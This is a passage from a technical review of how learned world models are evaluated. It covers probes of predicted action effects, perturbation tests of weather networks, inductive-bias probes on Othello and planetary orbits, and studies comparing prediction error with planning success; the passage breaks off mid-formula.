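The test has three stages, and each is meaningful only if the model passes the one before. First, a probe must be able to read the task variable from the model's encoding of real states. Second, the same kind of reading, applied to real outcomes, must detect the difference an action makes. Third, Vakalis compares the effect the model predicts with the real one. Without the first two stages, a bad score could come from the probe instead of the model's predictions.

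The table gives R² scores. In the last column, a score below zero is worse than predicting that the action has no effect.

| Task and model | Current variable | Real effects | Imagined effects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheetah, three LeWorldModel networks | 0.579 to 0.609 | 0.127 to 0.198 | −6.33 to −3.36 |
| Cheetah, five PreJEPA networks | passed | about 0.39 | −0.005 to 0.064 |
| Finger Spin, three LeWorldModel networks | 0.539 to 0.555 | 0.733 to 0.789 | −0.869, 0.287, 0.367 |

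The LeWorldModel networks encoded the cheetah's speed but got the effects of actions on it badly wrong. The speed-related part of the change in their activations was almost unrelated to the real effect and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. Comparing the activations as a whole would have missed this problem, because they moved in nearly the right direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.89 to the real change.

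PreJEPA mostly predicted effects that were too weak. In Finger Spin, where a simulated finger spins an object on a hinge, only one of three networks did worse than predicting no effect. But for every network in the table, the probe read outcomes less accurately from the predicted end state than from the real one. The evidence covers two simulated tasks over five steps. The Cheetah probe also detected real effects only weakly, so the size of the failure there deserves less weight than its presence in all three networks.

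A model can predict rewards accurately and still make this kind of error. Among five sizes of another model, TD-MPC2, the largest had nearly the smallest error in predicting rewards but the largest error in predicting task variables, and it planned very badly.

Resani and Shi (2026), in *Do-JEPA*, turned the comparison into a training method. They ran a simulator twice from the same saved state, once with an action and once with a reference action, and trained the model to predict the difference. For one model that learns from images, this reduced the error in predicted effects, measured in the model's internal states, by 28.4% compared with a control trained on the same data. Training from scratch this way made ordinary predictions less accurate, but fine-tuning an existing model did not.

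### Disturbing a weather model

Weather models allow a wider range of interventions because atmospheric scientists already know how the air should respond to many disturbances. In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, Hakim and Masanam (2023) tested Pangu-Weather, a neural network trained, without equations of motion, on reconstructed global weather from 1979 to 2017. They expected a local disturbance to affect the whole globe at once, since nothing in the training ruled that out.

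They started from an average season instead of the weather on a real day. The network would normally change this state by itself, so they subtracted that change at every step:

x(t+1) = N(x(t)) − [N(x̄) − x̄] + f

N is the network, x(t) the state of the atmosphere, x̄ the seasonal average, and f any disturbance added at each step. If x starts at x̄ and f is zero, the state never changes. Whatever develops must then come from the disturbance. Hakim and Masanam ran four experiments:

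- They warmed the air over part of the tropics by 0.1 °C a day. The winds nearby formed the pattern that theory predicts, and waves spread towards the poles over 20 days.
- They placed a trough of low pressure at the western end of the North Pacific storm track. It produced a chain of realistic storms moving east.
- They lowered the 500 hPa pressure surface, about 5.5 km up, in one place and left the air still. The wind first blew towards the low, then turned clockwise, and after six hours blew almost parallel to the pressure contours, as it should in the Northern Hemisphere.
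- They placed low-pressure systems of different strengths in the tropical Atlantic. Those weaker than about 5 hPa did not intensify, while stronger ones grew quickly into hurricanes. When the researchers removed all moisture from the air, a strong system decayed instead.

The disturbances spread outwards at plausible speeds, contrary to what the researchers had expected. Since the starting states were smoother than any real day in the training data, this is better evidence of learned physics than accurate forecasts of ordinary weather. But the agreement was qualitative. Hakim and Masanam did not run the same experiments in a physics-based model, so they could have missed a response with the right shape but the wrong rate.

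Later work found an error of this kind. In physics-based models, very small disturbances grow extremely fast at first, so each further improvement in the precision of the initial measurements brings less benefit. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found that this "butterfly effect" is missing from the version of Pangu-Weather that predicts 24 hours at a time, where small disturbances grow slowly and at the same rate whatever their size. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports that probabilistic forecasting models also have difficulty reproducing the rapid early growth.

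The version of Pangu-Weather that predicts one hour at a time matched the physics more closely than the 24-hour version, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3. Hassanzadeh and colleagues think the training data explain both results. The data leave out small, fast processes, so a model can learn their usual influence on large weather systems without reproducing their rapid error growth. The 24-hour version is much more useful for forecasting, but because it is less faithful to the physics, a scientist who used it to study the limits of predictability would get the wrong answer.

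Diggikar, Halem and Raman (2026), in *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency*, tested whether four models had learned how temperature and wind depend on each other. They ran each model for 30 days, until its forecast no longer matched the real weather. For the next 30 days they replaced its temperatures with the true ones every six hours and checked whether the winds improved too. The models' responses differed widely. Prithvi WxC and Aurora responded most strongly, and their winds improved even in the tropics, where temperature and wind are less closely linked.

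GraphCast responded least, and it became unstable when the researchers replaced temperatures at all 37 levels of the atmosphere. Leaving out the top 11 levels solved the problem. The inserted temperatures may not have fitted the winds GraphCast had already predicted, so the instability doesn't prove that it lacks the relevant physics. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025), MacMillan and Ouellette instead changed a feature inside GraphCast, in its activations, that corresponds to tropical cyclones. The hurricanes in its forecasts changed in physically consistent ways.

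## Testing how the model extrapolates to new tasks

Users often adapt a trained network to a new task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small set of new examples. A few examples can't determine the answer for every input, so the network has to extrapolate from them. Its inductive bias is its tendency to learn some functions rather than others when several fit the examples.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, turn this into a test for a world model. If a network trained on Othello games organises them by the board they lead to, then after a few examples of a new property of boards, it should give the same answer for any two games that reach the same board. Their inductive bias probe checks this for many invented properties. Unlike a linear probe, which reads activations, it compares only the network's outputs, so the result doesn't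 depend on whether the evaluator describes a disc as "black" or "mine".

### How the probe works

1. Choose the proposed state, and write φ(x) for the state that an input x leads to.
2. Toss a coin to give every state a label, 0 or 1. All inputs that lead to the same state share its label.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the network on a small sample of labelled inputs.
4. Record the copy's predictions on a fixed set of other inputs.
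5. Repeat from step 2 with new labels and a fresh copy.

Vafa and colleagues used 100 datasets of 100 examples each. The evaluator can't simply measure accuracy, because a state that is missing from the sample could have either label. Instead, the evaluator checks how often the predictions for two inputs agree. Let m_D(x) be the prediction for x after fine-tuning on dataset D. The two scores are

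R-IB = P( m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′) )

D-IB = 1 − P( m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) )

where P is the probability over random datasets and random pairs of inputs. R-IB measures whether the network respects state, by treating equal states alike. D-IB measures whether it distinguishes between different states. An evaluator needs both, for the same reason that a compression score needs a distinction score. A network that always answers 0 has a perfect R-IB and a D-IB of zero.

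### A worked example

The simplest environment in the study is a short line of positions. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Keyon Vafa compares it to a row of lily pads, with a frog that jumps between them and calls out "right", "left" or "stay". The frog starts on pad 1, and the state is the pad it is currently on.

Of the three test sequences, "right" and "right, right, left" end on pad 2, while "right, right" ends on pad 3. Each dataset contains two labelled examples: "right, right, stay, left", which ends on pad 2, and "right, stay, right", which ends on pad 3. Learner A copies the label of the example that ends on the same pad as the test sequence. Learner B copies the label of the example that ends with the same call. The table lists their predictions for the test sequences, in the order above, under the four equally likely labellings.

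| Labels of pads 2 and 3 | Learner A | Learner B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 and 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

R-IB is the share of rows in which the first two predictions, which are for the same pad, agree. Learner A's agree in all four rows, so its R-IB is 1. Learner B's agree in two, so its R-IB is 0.5. D-IB compares each of the first two predictions with the third, which makes eight comparisons, and is the share that differ. Learner A's predictions differ in four of them, so its D-IB is 0.5. Learner B's differ in two, so its D-IB is 0.25.

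Learner A does everything right but scores only 0.5 on D-IB, because two pads share a label half the time. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale their published scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

They trained five types of network on random walks along the line. With five pads, every network's top-ranked next move was always legal. The probe scores were high for two pads but fell as the line grew longer. At five pads, the transformer had an R-IB of 0.483 and a D-IB of 0.677. The best network, with scores of 0.782 and 0.921, was an LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time and updates a memory at each step. The transformer may have done worse because updating a memory this way is a natural method for tracking the frog's position.

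### Othello boards with the same legal moves

In a random sample of Othello games, two sequences that reach the same board almost always contain the same moves in a different order. A network could therefore score well by checking which moves occur, without working out the board. To prevent this, Vafa and colleagues tested the networks on 210 openings that all rearrange the same ten moves.

The table compares networks trained to predict Othello moves with untrained networks given the same fine-tuning. The last column is from a separate experiment, in which the networks learned to predict whether the board holds more black or more white discs.

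| Network | R-IB, untrained → trained | D-IB, untrained → trained | Accuracy on disc majority, untrained → trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RNN | 0.228 → 0.632 | 0.990 → 0.797 | 75.5% → 79.2% |
| LSTM | 0.438 → 0.563 | 0.681 → 0.610 | 78.6% → 90.1% |
| Transformer | 0.708 → 0.703 | 0.843 → 0.624 | 75.4% → 95.6% |
| Mamba | 0.303 → 0.682 | 0.929 → 0.728 | 81.6% → 93.7% |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 → 0.653 | 0.896 → 0.694 | 82.1% → 97.0% |

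All five trained networks chose legal moves more than 99% of the time, but none came close to a perfect score on the probe. Training on Othello lowered D-IB in every case, probably partly because an untrained network's predictions are more arbitrary and so differ between boards whether or not the network can distinguish them.

Vafa and colleagues suspected that the trained networks group boards by their legal moves, since their training only required them to predict a legal move. To check, they calculated D-IB separately for pairs of different boards that have the same legal moves and pairs that don't. The transformer scored 0.458 on pairs with the same legal moves and 0.625 on the others. The other four networks also scored lower on pairs with the same legal moves, as did all five on the lily pads, where every pad except the first and last allows all three moves.

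They also fine-tuned networks to output the whole board. The predicted boards often contained errors, but their legal moves frequently matched those on the true board. The networks were recovering enough of the board to determine the legal next moves.

This result and the success of linear probes at reading nearly every square from Othello-GPT could both hold. A linear probe trains on a great many boards to find whatever information the activations contain, while a network trained on only 100 new examples will tend to rely on whichever information is easiest to use. The activations could therefore contain the full board even if the network relies on the set of legal moves, or on the latest move.

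The coin tosses also make the test harsh. If a network represents the board as 64 separate squares, its representations of two boards that differ by one disc will be very similar, so it will often give them the same label. That lowers D-IB even though the network represents the board correctly. This effect can't explain the low R-IB, because such a network should have the same representation for any two games that reach the same board.

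The scores also depend on the number of examples. When Vafa and colleagues increased it from 10 to 500, the transformer's R-IB fell from 0.862 to 0.578 and its D-IB rose from 0.363 to 0.853. Evaluators should therefore compare networks only when the number of examples is the same.

### Do better scores mean better transfer?

If the probe works, networks with better scores should learn new facts about the board more accurately. Besides disc majority, Vafa and colleagues tested two other functions of the board: whether Black has more discs in the top or the bottom half, and whether Black has more discs along the edge. Training on Othello improved every network's accuracy on all three. The trained transformer reached 95.6%, 96.5% and 99.6%, so a network with a mediocre probe score may still have learned something reusable about the board.

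To compare the networks, Vafa and colleagues combined the two scores into the ratio R-IB / (1 − D-IB) and correlated it with accuracy on each function. They report correlations of 0.477, 0.653 and 0.960 without their signs, and conclude that networks with better probe scores transfer better. But all three correlations are negative when calculated from the published scores, so networks with a higher ratio tended to transfer worse.

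Much of this result comes from the untrained RNN. Its D-IB of 0.990 makes the denominator tiny, so its ratio is about 23, while the other nine networks have ratios between 1.4 and 4.5. It also had the lowest accuracy on the edge task. Without it, the strongest correlation weakens from −0.96 to about −0.43, which still has the wrong sign. R-IB alone predicts transfer better, with positive correlations of roughly 0.5 to 0.8. Ten networks are too few for a firm conclusion, but the evidence doesn't support using the combined ratio to predict transfer.

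### Planets and the law of gravity

The study's best-known experiment is about planets. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Kepler could predict the orbits very well but could not explain them. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravity that also applies to many other problems:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network that predicts orbits has learned Newton's law of gravitation.

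They simulated ten million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets, and recorded the bodies' positions at regular intervals. They converted each coordinate into one of 7,000 tokens, which covered the range from −50 to 50 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun). They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the resulting 20 billion tokens.

The model's predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousand times smaller than that of a baseline that always repeats the planet's last known position.

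The Newtonian state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. These are continuous, so two states are rarely equal, and Vafa and colleagues used a more general version of the probe. They fine-tuned the transformer on 100 small datasets whose outputs were random linear functions of the state, and measured how similar its predictions for two inputs were across the datasets:

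Î(x, x′) = −E_D[ (m_D(x) − m_D(x′))² ]

The closer this is to zero, the more similar the predictions. They calculated the same quantity for an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state and learns from the same data. If the transformer extrapolated from the Newtonian state, then whenever the oracle made similar predictions for a pair, the transformer would too. But it often made similar predictions for very different states, and different predictions for very similar ones.

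#### Five formulas for one force

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force itself. They trained it on 1% of the true forces on the planets in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. Next, they trained it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data, produced a different formula for each of five samples of the transformer's predictions.

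| Sample | Formula for the force |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five laws don't include distance. The same procedure recovered the true law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples, so it works when the predictions are good enough.

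Vafa and colleagues say the transformer behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from one test set and one fine-tuned network, which computes a single fixed function. The formulas probably differ because of how symbolic regression behaves when the predictions follow no simple law. The network still failed to learn gravity, but the different formulas aren't evidence that it switches between five laws.

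A planet much lighter than its sun follows nearly the same path whatever its own mass, so the path gives almost no information about that mass, one of the two in Newton's formula. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by providing two known forces from each test system. They also trained a second transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies move noticeably. It did no better on the probe, and the formula for its predicted forces was m₁/exp(r).

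A smaller experiment tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three language models from 2025. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. The prompt said that a planet was orbiting a sun but did not say that the values were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. These models could all state Newton's law if asked, so the experiment tests whether a model applies a law without being told that it is relevant. Newer models might do much better.

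### The reply: an ellipse or a force

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the failure came from how Vafa and colleagues built and trained the transformer. Liu and colleagues changed three things.

**Continuous coordinates.** The original transformer starts with an unrelated list of numbers for each of its 7,000 tokens per coordinate. It therefore has to learn from data that token 3,500 is next to token 3,501. When Liu and colleagues fitted linear probes to the token lists in the released network, they recovered the coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86. A circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. In a simpler problem with sine waves, they found that

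1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × D^(−1.15) × V^(1.33)

where D is the number of training tokens and V the number of different tokens. At this rate, doubling V requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. Feeding the coordinates in as ordinary numbers avoids the problem.

**Noisy training contexts.** Vafa and colleagues had found that continuous coordinates worked worse than tokens. Liu and colleagues trace this to errors that build up during a rollout and can send the planet into the sun or off to infinity. They added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to predict well from slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, continuous coordinates beat tokens at every size of training set. Vafa and colleagues had trained without noise on a lot of data, and in that setting continuous coordinates could do worse than tokens.

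**A short context.** These two changes made the predictions better but did not produce a network that works with forces. For that, Liu and colleagues limited the number of past positions the network can see. Newton's laws explain why two positions are enough. For a short time step Δt, with **r** as the planet's position relative to the sun and M as the sun's mass,

**r**(t + Δt) ≈ 2**r**(t) − **r**(t − Δt) + Δt² **a**(t), where **a** = −GM **r** / |**r**|³

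The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. The last term bends the path towards the sun. The acceleration **a** is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network given only two positions has to compute something equivalent to this last term.

Liu and colleagues used linear probes to look for forces and for the measurements of the ellipse, such as its length, width and orientation.

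| Positions in context | R² for forces | R² for the ellipse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

They call the first network Newtonian and the second Keplerian. At context lengths in between, the networks changed gradually from one type to the other. The longer context also gave better long-range predictions, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two.

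### What the reply settles

Liu and colleagues show convincingly that design choices affect which quantities are easy to read from a network. The original result therefore can't support a general claim that transformers can't represent forces.

It is less clear whether they have fixed the problem Vafa and colleagues found, because they did not repeat the inductive bias probe or fine-tune their networks to predict forces. Those tests matter because, as the Othello results show, a board can be readable from a network's activations even when the fine-tuned network groups games in some other way. The two-position network might learn forces from a few examples, but a linear probe can't establish that.

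Their setting is also simpler. It has one planet, one time step and a sun fixed at the centre, and GM is always 1. The masses never vary, so the acceleration depends only on the planet's position, which is one of the network's inputs. An untrained network would therefore be a useful baseline for the R² of 0.999. The poor map of tokens also may not have caused the original failure. The original transformer predicted positions with extreme accuracy, so its later layers may have recovered distances in a form that a linear probe of the token lists would miss.

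In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) ran the closest thing to a repeat of the force test. They kept the 7,000 tokens and fine-tuned several versions of an orbit transformer on 25 known forces from each orbit. They measured the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true forces, which is 1 if the directions match and 0 if they are at right angles. The force always points at the star, so a network that has learned anything about gravity should predict its direction easily.

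The ordinary transformer averaged 0.337 over 16 orbits. Another version, which predicted each planet's movement relative to its star and was also trained to predict its next internal state from its current one, averaged 0.544. Without further fine-tuning, it also scored higher when the star's mass was doubled, 0.413 to 0.271. These results come from a single training run of each version, and 0.544 is still far from 1. But they support Liu and colleagues' general point with a test much closer to the original. The version that forecast ordinary orbits most accurately did not learn forces best, so forecasting accuracy would have been a poor way to choose which network to fine-tune.

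Larger physics models are just as sensitive to their design and training. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five designs, each in one version trained from scratch and three pretrained versions of different sizes. How well a model generalised depended on its design, the kind of physics, the timescale and the starting conditions. Neither pretraining nor greater size reliably removed these weaknesses.

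### Is the ellipse-based model false?

A lone planet around a fixed sun moves in an ellipse. Liu and colleagues nonetheless treat the Keplerian network as a curve-fitter that lacks real understanding, while other researchers count learning Kepler's laws as a success. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) reports that the frequencies in a model's internal states followed Kepler's rule relating the size of an orbit to its period, and treats this as a sign that the model captured a real physical regularity.

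For the orbits in Liu and colleagues' data, the two descriptions even contain the same information. The planet's speed v and its distance r from the sun give a, half the length of the ellipse:

v²/2 − GM/r = −GM/(2a)

The direction of travel then determines the ellipse's shape and orientation. Conversely, the ellipse, the planet's position on it and which way round the planet orbits determine its velocity. Either description is enough to calculate every later position.

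*Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) calls a model faithful if it meets two conditions. Predicting the next internal state must give the same result as observing the next real state and encoding it, and different real states must never share an internal state. A network that tracked the ellipse and the planet's place on it could meet both conditions. It would then be a true model of undisturbed orbits, using different variables from Newton's.

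The difference would matter if a passing body suddenly changed the planet's velocity. Two time steps later, the Newtonian network would have two new positions and could predict the orbit as before. The Keplerian network would still have up to 98 positions from the old ellipse in its context, and it was not trained to ignore them. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that works with forces would perform better in unfamiliar situations. Disturbing the planet's orbit would test this directly.

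Neither network could predict how the orbit would change if the Sun were 5% heavier. On Jacob Andreas's scale, that question requires a gravitational simulator. GM was 1 in every training example, so even the Newtonian network has learned only how a sun of that mass pulls on a planet. The Keplerian network is the better choice for forecasting undisturbed orbits because it is more accurate over long periods. Finding the law of gravity would require training a network on suns of different masses and testing whether it uses the mass correctly.

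## Comparing prediction error with planning success

Forecasting accuracy was a poor guide to which orbit network would learn forces best. It can also be a poor guide to which learned simulator will help a planner most, although researchers often choose between simulators by comparing their prediction errors. They can test whether lower error leads to better plans by giving several simulators to the same planner and comparing the results.

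### How to run the comparison

1. Choose models that differ in how accurately they predict.
2. On held-out data, measure each model's one-step error, and its rollout error over as many steps as the planner will look ahead.
3. Give every model the same planner, starting positions, goals and amount of computation. Carry out the chosen actions in the environment and record how often the planner succeeds.
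4. Repeat with several random seeds, then compare the errors with the success rates.
5. Replace the model with a perfect simulator and run the same planner again.

Most planners in the studies below use the cross-entropy method. The planner samples many random action sequences, and the model predicts where each one leads. The planner scores the predicted outcomes, keeps the best few sequences, samples new ones close to them, and repeats this several times. It then carries out some or all of the resulting sequence and plans again from what it observes.

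Small changes to the test can have large effects on the results, so step 3 needs care. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026) tested one released model on the same 50 episodes with two kinds of goal. The model reached 84% of the goals when each was the position 25 steps later in a recording, but only 8% when each was the recorded episode's own target. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (Cheung and He, 2026) found that an unmodified model scored from 58% to 84% on a cube-moving task, depending only on the evaluation seed.

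Step 5 separates the model's faults from the planner's. Chu and colleagues warn that treating the two as one hides whether a failure comes from wrong dynamics, a wrong objective or a poor search. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) explains how to make the replacement for a model that works with images. The researcher copies the environment's current state into a second simulator, runs the candidate actions there, and renders the final image. The model's encoder then turns that image into an internal state, which the planner scores as usual. If success stays low, inaccurate predictions can't be the main cause. Copying the state can be difficult. In PushT, a block-pushing task, setting the positions doesn't restore the physics engine's internal state, so the researchers had to replay every action from the start of the episode.

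Researchers also need to check the prediction error before comparing it with planning success. Many recent models predict their own next internal state instead of the next image, so their errors have no common unit. A model can also reduce its error by making all its internal states nearly alike, as in Zhu's example of a constant summary. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) reports a real case in which removing the part of training that keeps the internal states spread out lowered the prediction error by four orders of magnitude but made planning worse on every task. Cheung and He avoid this problem with a decoder that translates internal states into physical quantities such as positions. They fit it to encodings of real observations, then apply it unchanged to the model's predictions.

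### Objective mismatch

The concern that prediction error is a poor guide got its name from Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. They point out that a typical system solves two separate problems:

Training: choose θ to maximise Σᵢ log p_θ(s′ᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ)

Planning: choose a₁, …, a_T to maximise E[ Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Training adjusts the model's parameters to give a high probability to each recorded next state. Planning searches for the actions with the highest expected reward. The training objective doesn't include the reward, so a mistake at a critical moment counts no more than the same mistake anywhere else.

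Lambert and colleagues trained 1,000 models of Cart Pole and 2,400 of Half Cheetah, a running task. They compared the probability each model gave to recorded transitions with the reward a planner earned using that model. The planner tended to earn more with models that gave higher probability to transitions from expert behaviour, but they found no clear trend when the transitions came from data covering the whole range of states.

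They also altered a Cart Pole model to make it plan badly, searching for changes to its last layer (about 1% of its parameters) that would lower the reward without making the predictions worse. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while the model's score on the validation data slightly improved. An adversarial search doesn't show how often such models arise in ordinary training, but it proves that a model can have a serious fault that the usual score doesn't detect.

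One remedy was to give more weight in training to transitions near an expert's path. This helped when there was little data, but it requires knowing a good path in advance. Training only on data very close to the path made planning worse, because the planner sometimes strayed from the path and the model had not learned what happened away from it.

A planner can also make a model's errors more harmful. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) notes that an agent may seek out the few states where an otherwise accurate model is wrong. If a model mistakenly predicts a large reward for one unusual action, the planner will choose that action. An agent can also behave in ways that never expose an inaccurate model's errors. *Skill-JEPA* (2026) cites evidence that a model's accuracy is a good guide to planning success when measured on the states the planner reaches, but not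 when measured on the training data.

Value equivalence is one response to objective mismatch, and *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys others. But an evaluator who finds a weak correlation between prediction error and planning success first needs to know why, because there are several possible causes and each requires a different test.

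| Possible cause | Test |
| --- | --- |
| Errors affect facts that matter to the decision in some models but not in others | Measure the error separately for each state variable and for rare events |
| Small errors grow during a rollout | Measure the error over the same number of steps as the planner looks ahead |
| The planner has a poor objective or search method | Use a perfect simulator, or change only the objective or search |
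| The models are too similar to show a correlation | Compare the expected difference in success with the variation between seeds |

### Errors on variables that matter

*Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) tested the first cause by keeping the total error nearly fixed and changing which variables it affected. In its 8×8 grid world, an agent has to pick up a key, open a door in a wall and reach a goal. Twelve numbers between 0 and 1 describe the state. Six matter for the task: the agent's two coordinates, the key's two coordinates, whether the agent is carrying the key, and whether the door is open. The other six describe a colour, a bit that flips at every step, and the positions of two distracting objects.

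Most of the models in the study are not neural networks. They apply the true rules and then add random noise, with separate amounts for the relevant and irrelevant variables. Wang and colleagues define decision-relevant prediction error as

DRPE = E[ (1/H) Σₜ Σⱼ wⱼ (ŝₜⱼ − sₜⱼ)² ]

Here sₜⱼ is the true value of variable j at step t of a rollout, ŝₜⱼ is the predicted value, and H is the length of the rollout (ten steps). E is the average over starting states and actions. The weights wⱼ add to 1 and are zero for irrelevant variables. If all twelve variables have a weight of 1/12, the result is the total error.

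| Model | Total error | Relevant error | Success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True rules, no added noise | 0.020 | 0.000 | 97% |
| Noise on irrelevant variables only | 0.151 | 0.000 | 97% |
| Noise mostly on relevant variables | 0.152 | 0.234 | 37% |

The first model still has some error because the distracting objects move at random. The other two have almost the same total error, but their success rates differ by 60 percentage points. Most of the third model's relevant error comes from two variables, whether the agent is carrying the key and whether the door is open. With that amount of noise, their average squared errors are about 0.65 and 0.71, compared with about 0.014 for each of the four coordinates. The equally weighted average of all six is about 0.23.

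Across all 55 models, the rank correlation with success was −0.25 for total error and −0.84 for relevant error. A value of −1 would mean that a model with less error always succeeded more often. Wang and colleagues also tried weights based on how much each variable affects the value of a state, but these worked no better than equal weights on the relevant variables.

Part of this result follows from the planner's design. The planner scores each predicted state by looking up its exact value in a table, using only the six relevant variables, so errors in the other six can't affect its choices, as Wang and colleagues prove. It also rounds the predicted coordinates to the nearest square, so small errors often have no effect. Success stayed at 97% under low noise on the relevant variables and fell sharply only when the noise became large enough to put the agent or key on the wrong square. The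 experiment is therefore good evidence that total error can be badly misleading, but not that error in the relevant variables will predict success equally well with other planners.

Among the seven neural networks in the set of 55 models, neither error measure predicted planning success. Both had a rank correlation of +0.43 with success, so networks with more error tended to succeed slightly more often, though seven networks are too few to conclude much. The network trained only on the relevant variables had the lowest relevant error, 0.011, but succeeded just 4% of the time. Its rollouts drifted into states unlike its training data. Another network, with a relevant error of 0.383, succeeded 70% of the time.

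A separate network, trained on random behaviour, had small average errors on every variable, but an agent planning with it never reached the goal. An agent acting at random rarely picks up the key, so the network had hardly any examples of this event. When the agent took the key, the network predicted 0.19 for "carrying", below the 0.5 needed to open the door, so every plan that went through the door looked useless. An average over ordinary transitions hides this kind of fault, so an evaluator should also measure the error on events the task depends on.

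In a second version of the task, the colour mattered because it determined which of two squares was the goal and which was a hazard. A model with noise on the colour fell from 97% to 82% success, while a model with noise on the flipping bit stayed at 97% even though its total error was slightly higher.

The evaluator also has to know which variables matter. Wang and colleagues tried to estimate this without the true values, by learning a value function and measuring how much it changed when they altered each variable. The method gave about 40% of the weight to irrelevant variables, and the resulting measure was no better than total error. With the artificial models, leaving out some relevant variables did no harm, because the noise affected all the relevant variables together, but wrongly including colour weakened the correlation from −0.98 to −0.45. Relevant error is therefore useful mainly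 when someone already understands the task, as an engineer might for a robot that has to lift a particular cup.

### Errors that grow during a rollout

In the grid world, noise on the relevant variables reduced planning success more when the planner searched four steps ahead than when it searched one or two, because the noise accumulated. Noise on the irrelevant variables did not reduce success at any depth. An evaluator who measures only one-step error could therefore underestimate how badly a model will perform with a planner that searches further ahead.

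Rollout error is a better measure, but it doesn't always predict planning success. *How Latent Transition Geometry Matters for Planning in World Models* (2026) compared error over five steps with success while scaling the models' responses up or down. Reducing the scale to zero increased the error and lowered success in all nine settings. But in one setting of Reacher, a simulated arm task, halving the scale increased the error and improved success. The researchers also adjusted models to have similar five-step errors, and their success still differed on three of four tasks, though only slightly on one of the three.

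### The LeWorldModel reproduction

In Singh's reproduction of LeWorldModel, the less accurate model planned better. LeWorldModel is an 18-million-parameter network that turns each camera image into 192 numbers and predicts how actions will change those numbers. Singh tested it on TwoRoom, in which a dot has to move around two rooms connected by a door.

The table compares three trained versions. One-step error is relative to a prediction that nothing moves, so 1 matches that baseline and lower is better. A goal "25 steps away" is the position 25 steps later in a recording. Each success rate comes from 50 episodes.

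| Version | One-step error | Goal 25 steps away, limit 50 | Goal 100 steps away, limit 50 | Goal 100 steps away, limit 150 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singh's early version | 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| Original release | 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| Singh's corrected version | 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% |
| Random actions | – | 18% | 0% | 2% |

At short range, the versions with lower error succeeded more often, although the differences between the corrected version and the others were not statistically significant. At long range, the least accurate version succeeded by far the most often. With a limit of 50 steps, the two more accurate versions finished farther from the goal on average than random actions did. They moved too far, often in the wrong direction, rather than getting stuck. More time therefore hardly helped them, but it raised the least accurate version's success rate from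 54% to 80%.

Singh warns that prediction accuracy may not have caused the difference. The least accurate version sees one past image, while the other two see three, and each version was trained only once. The distant goals were also unusual. No recording lasted more than 101 frames, so only episodes in which the recorded agent ran out of time were long enough to provide such goals. The agent had reached its own target in only 91 of those 6,056 episodes.

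Some validation errors in the study were initially up to 300 times too high because a layer that rescales the activations was using outdated statistics. Correcting the statistics fixed the measurements without changing any of the trained weights. Choosing models by the faulty scores would mostly have meant choosing them by how well that layer was calibrated.

### When the planner's objective is at fault

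A follow-up, *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026), investigated the cause of the long-range failures. Compounding error was not a good explanation. Even 75 steps ahead, the corrected version's error was only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing moves, and the planner planned at most 25 steps ahead.

The planner scores each action sequence by the squared distance between the predicted final state and the goal, both as the network encodes them:

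cost = ‖ẑ_T − z_goal‖²

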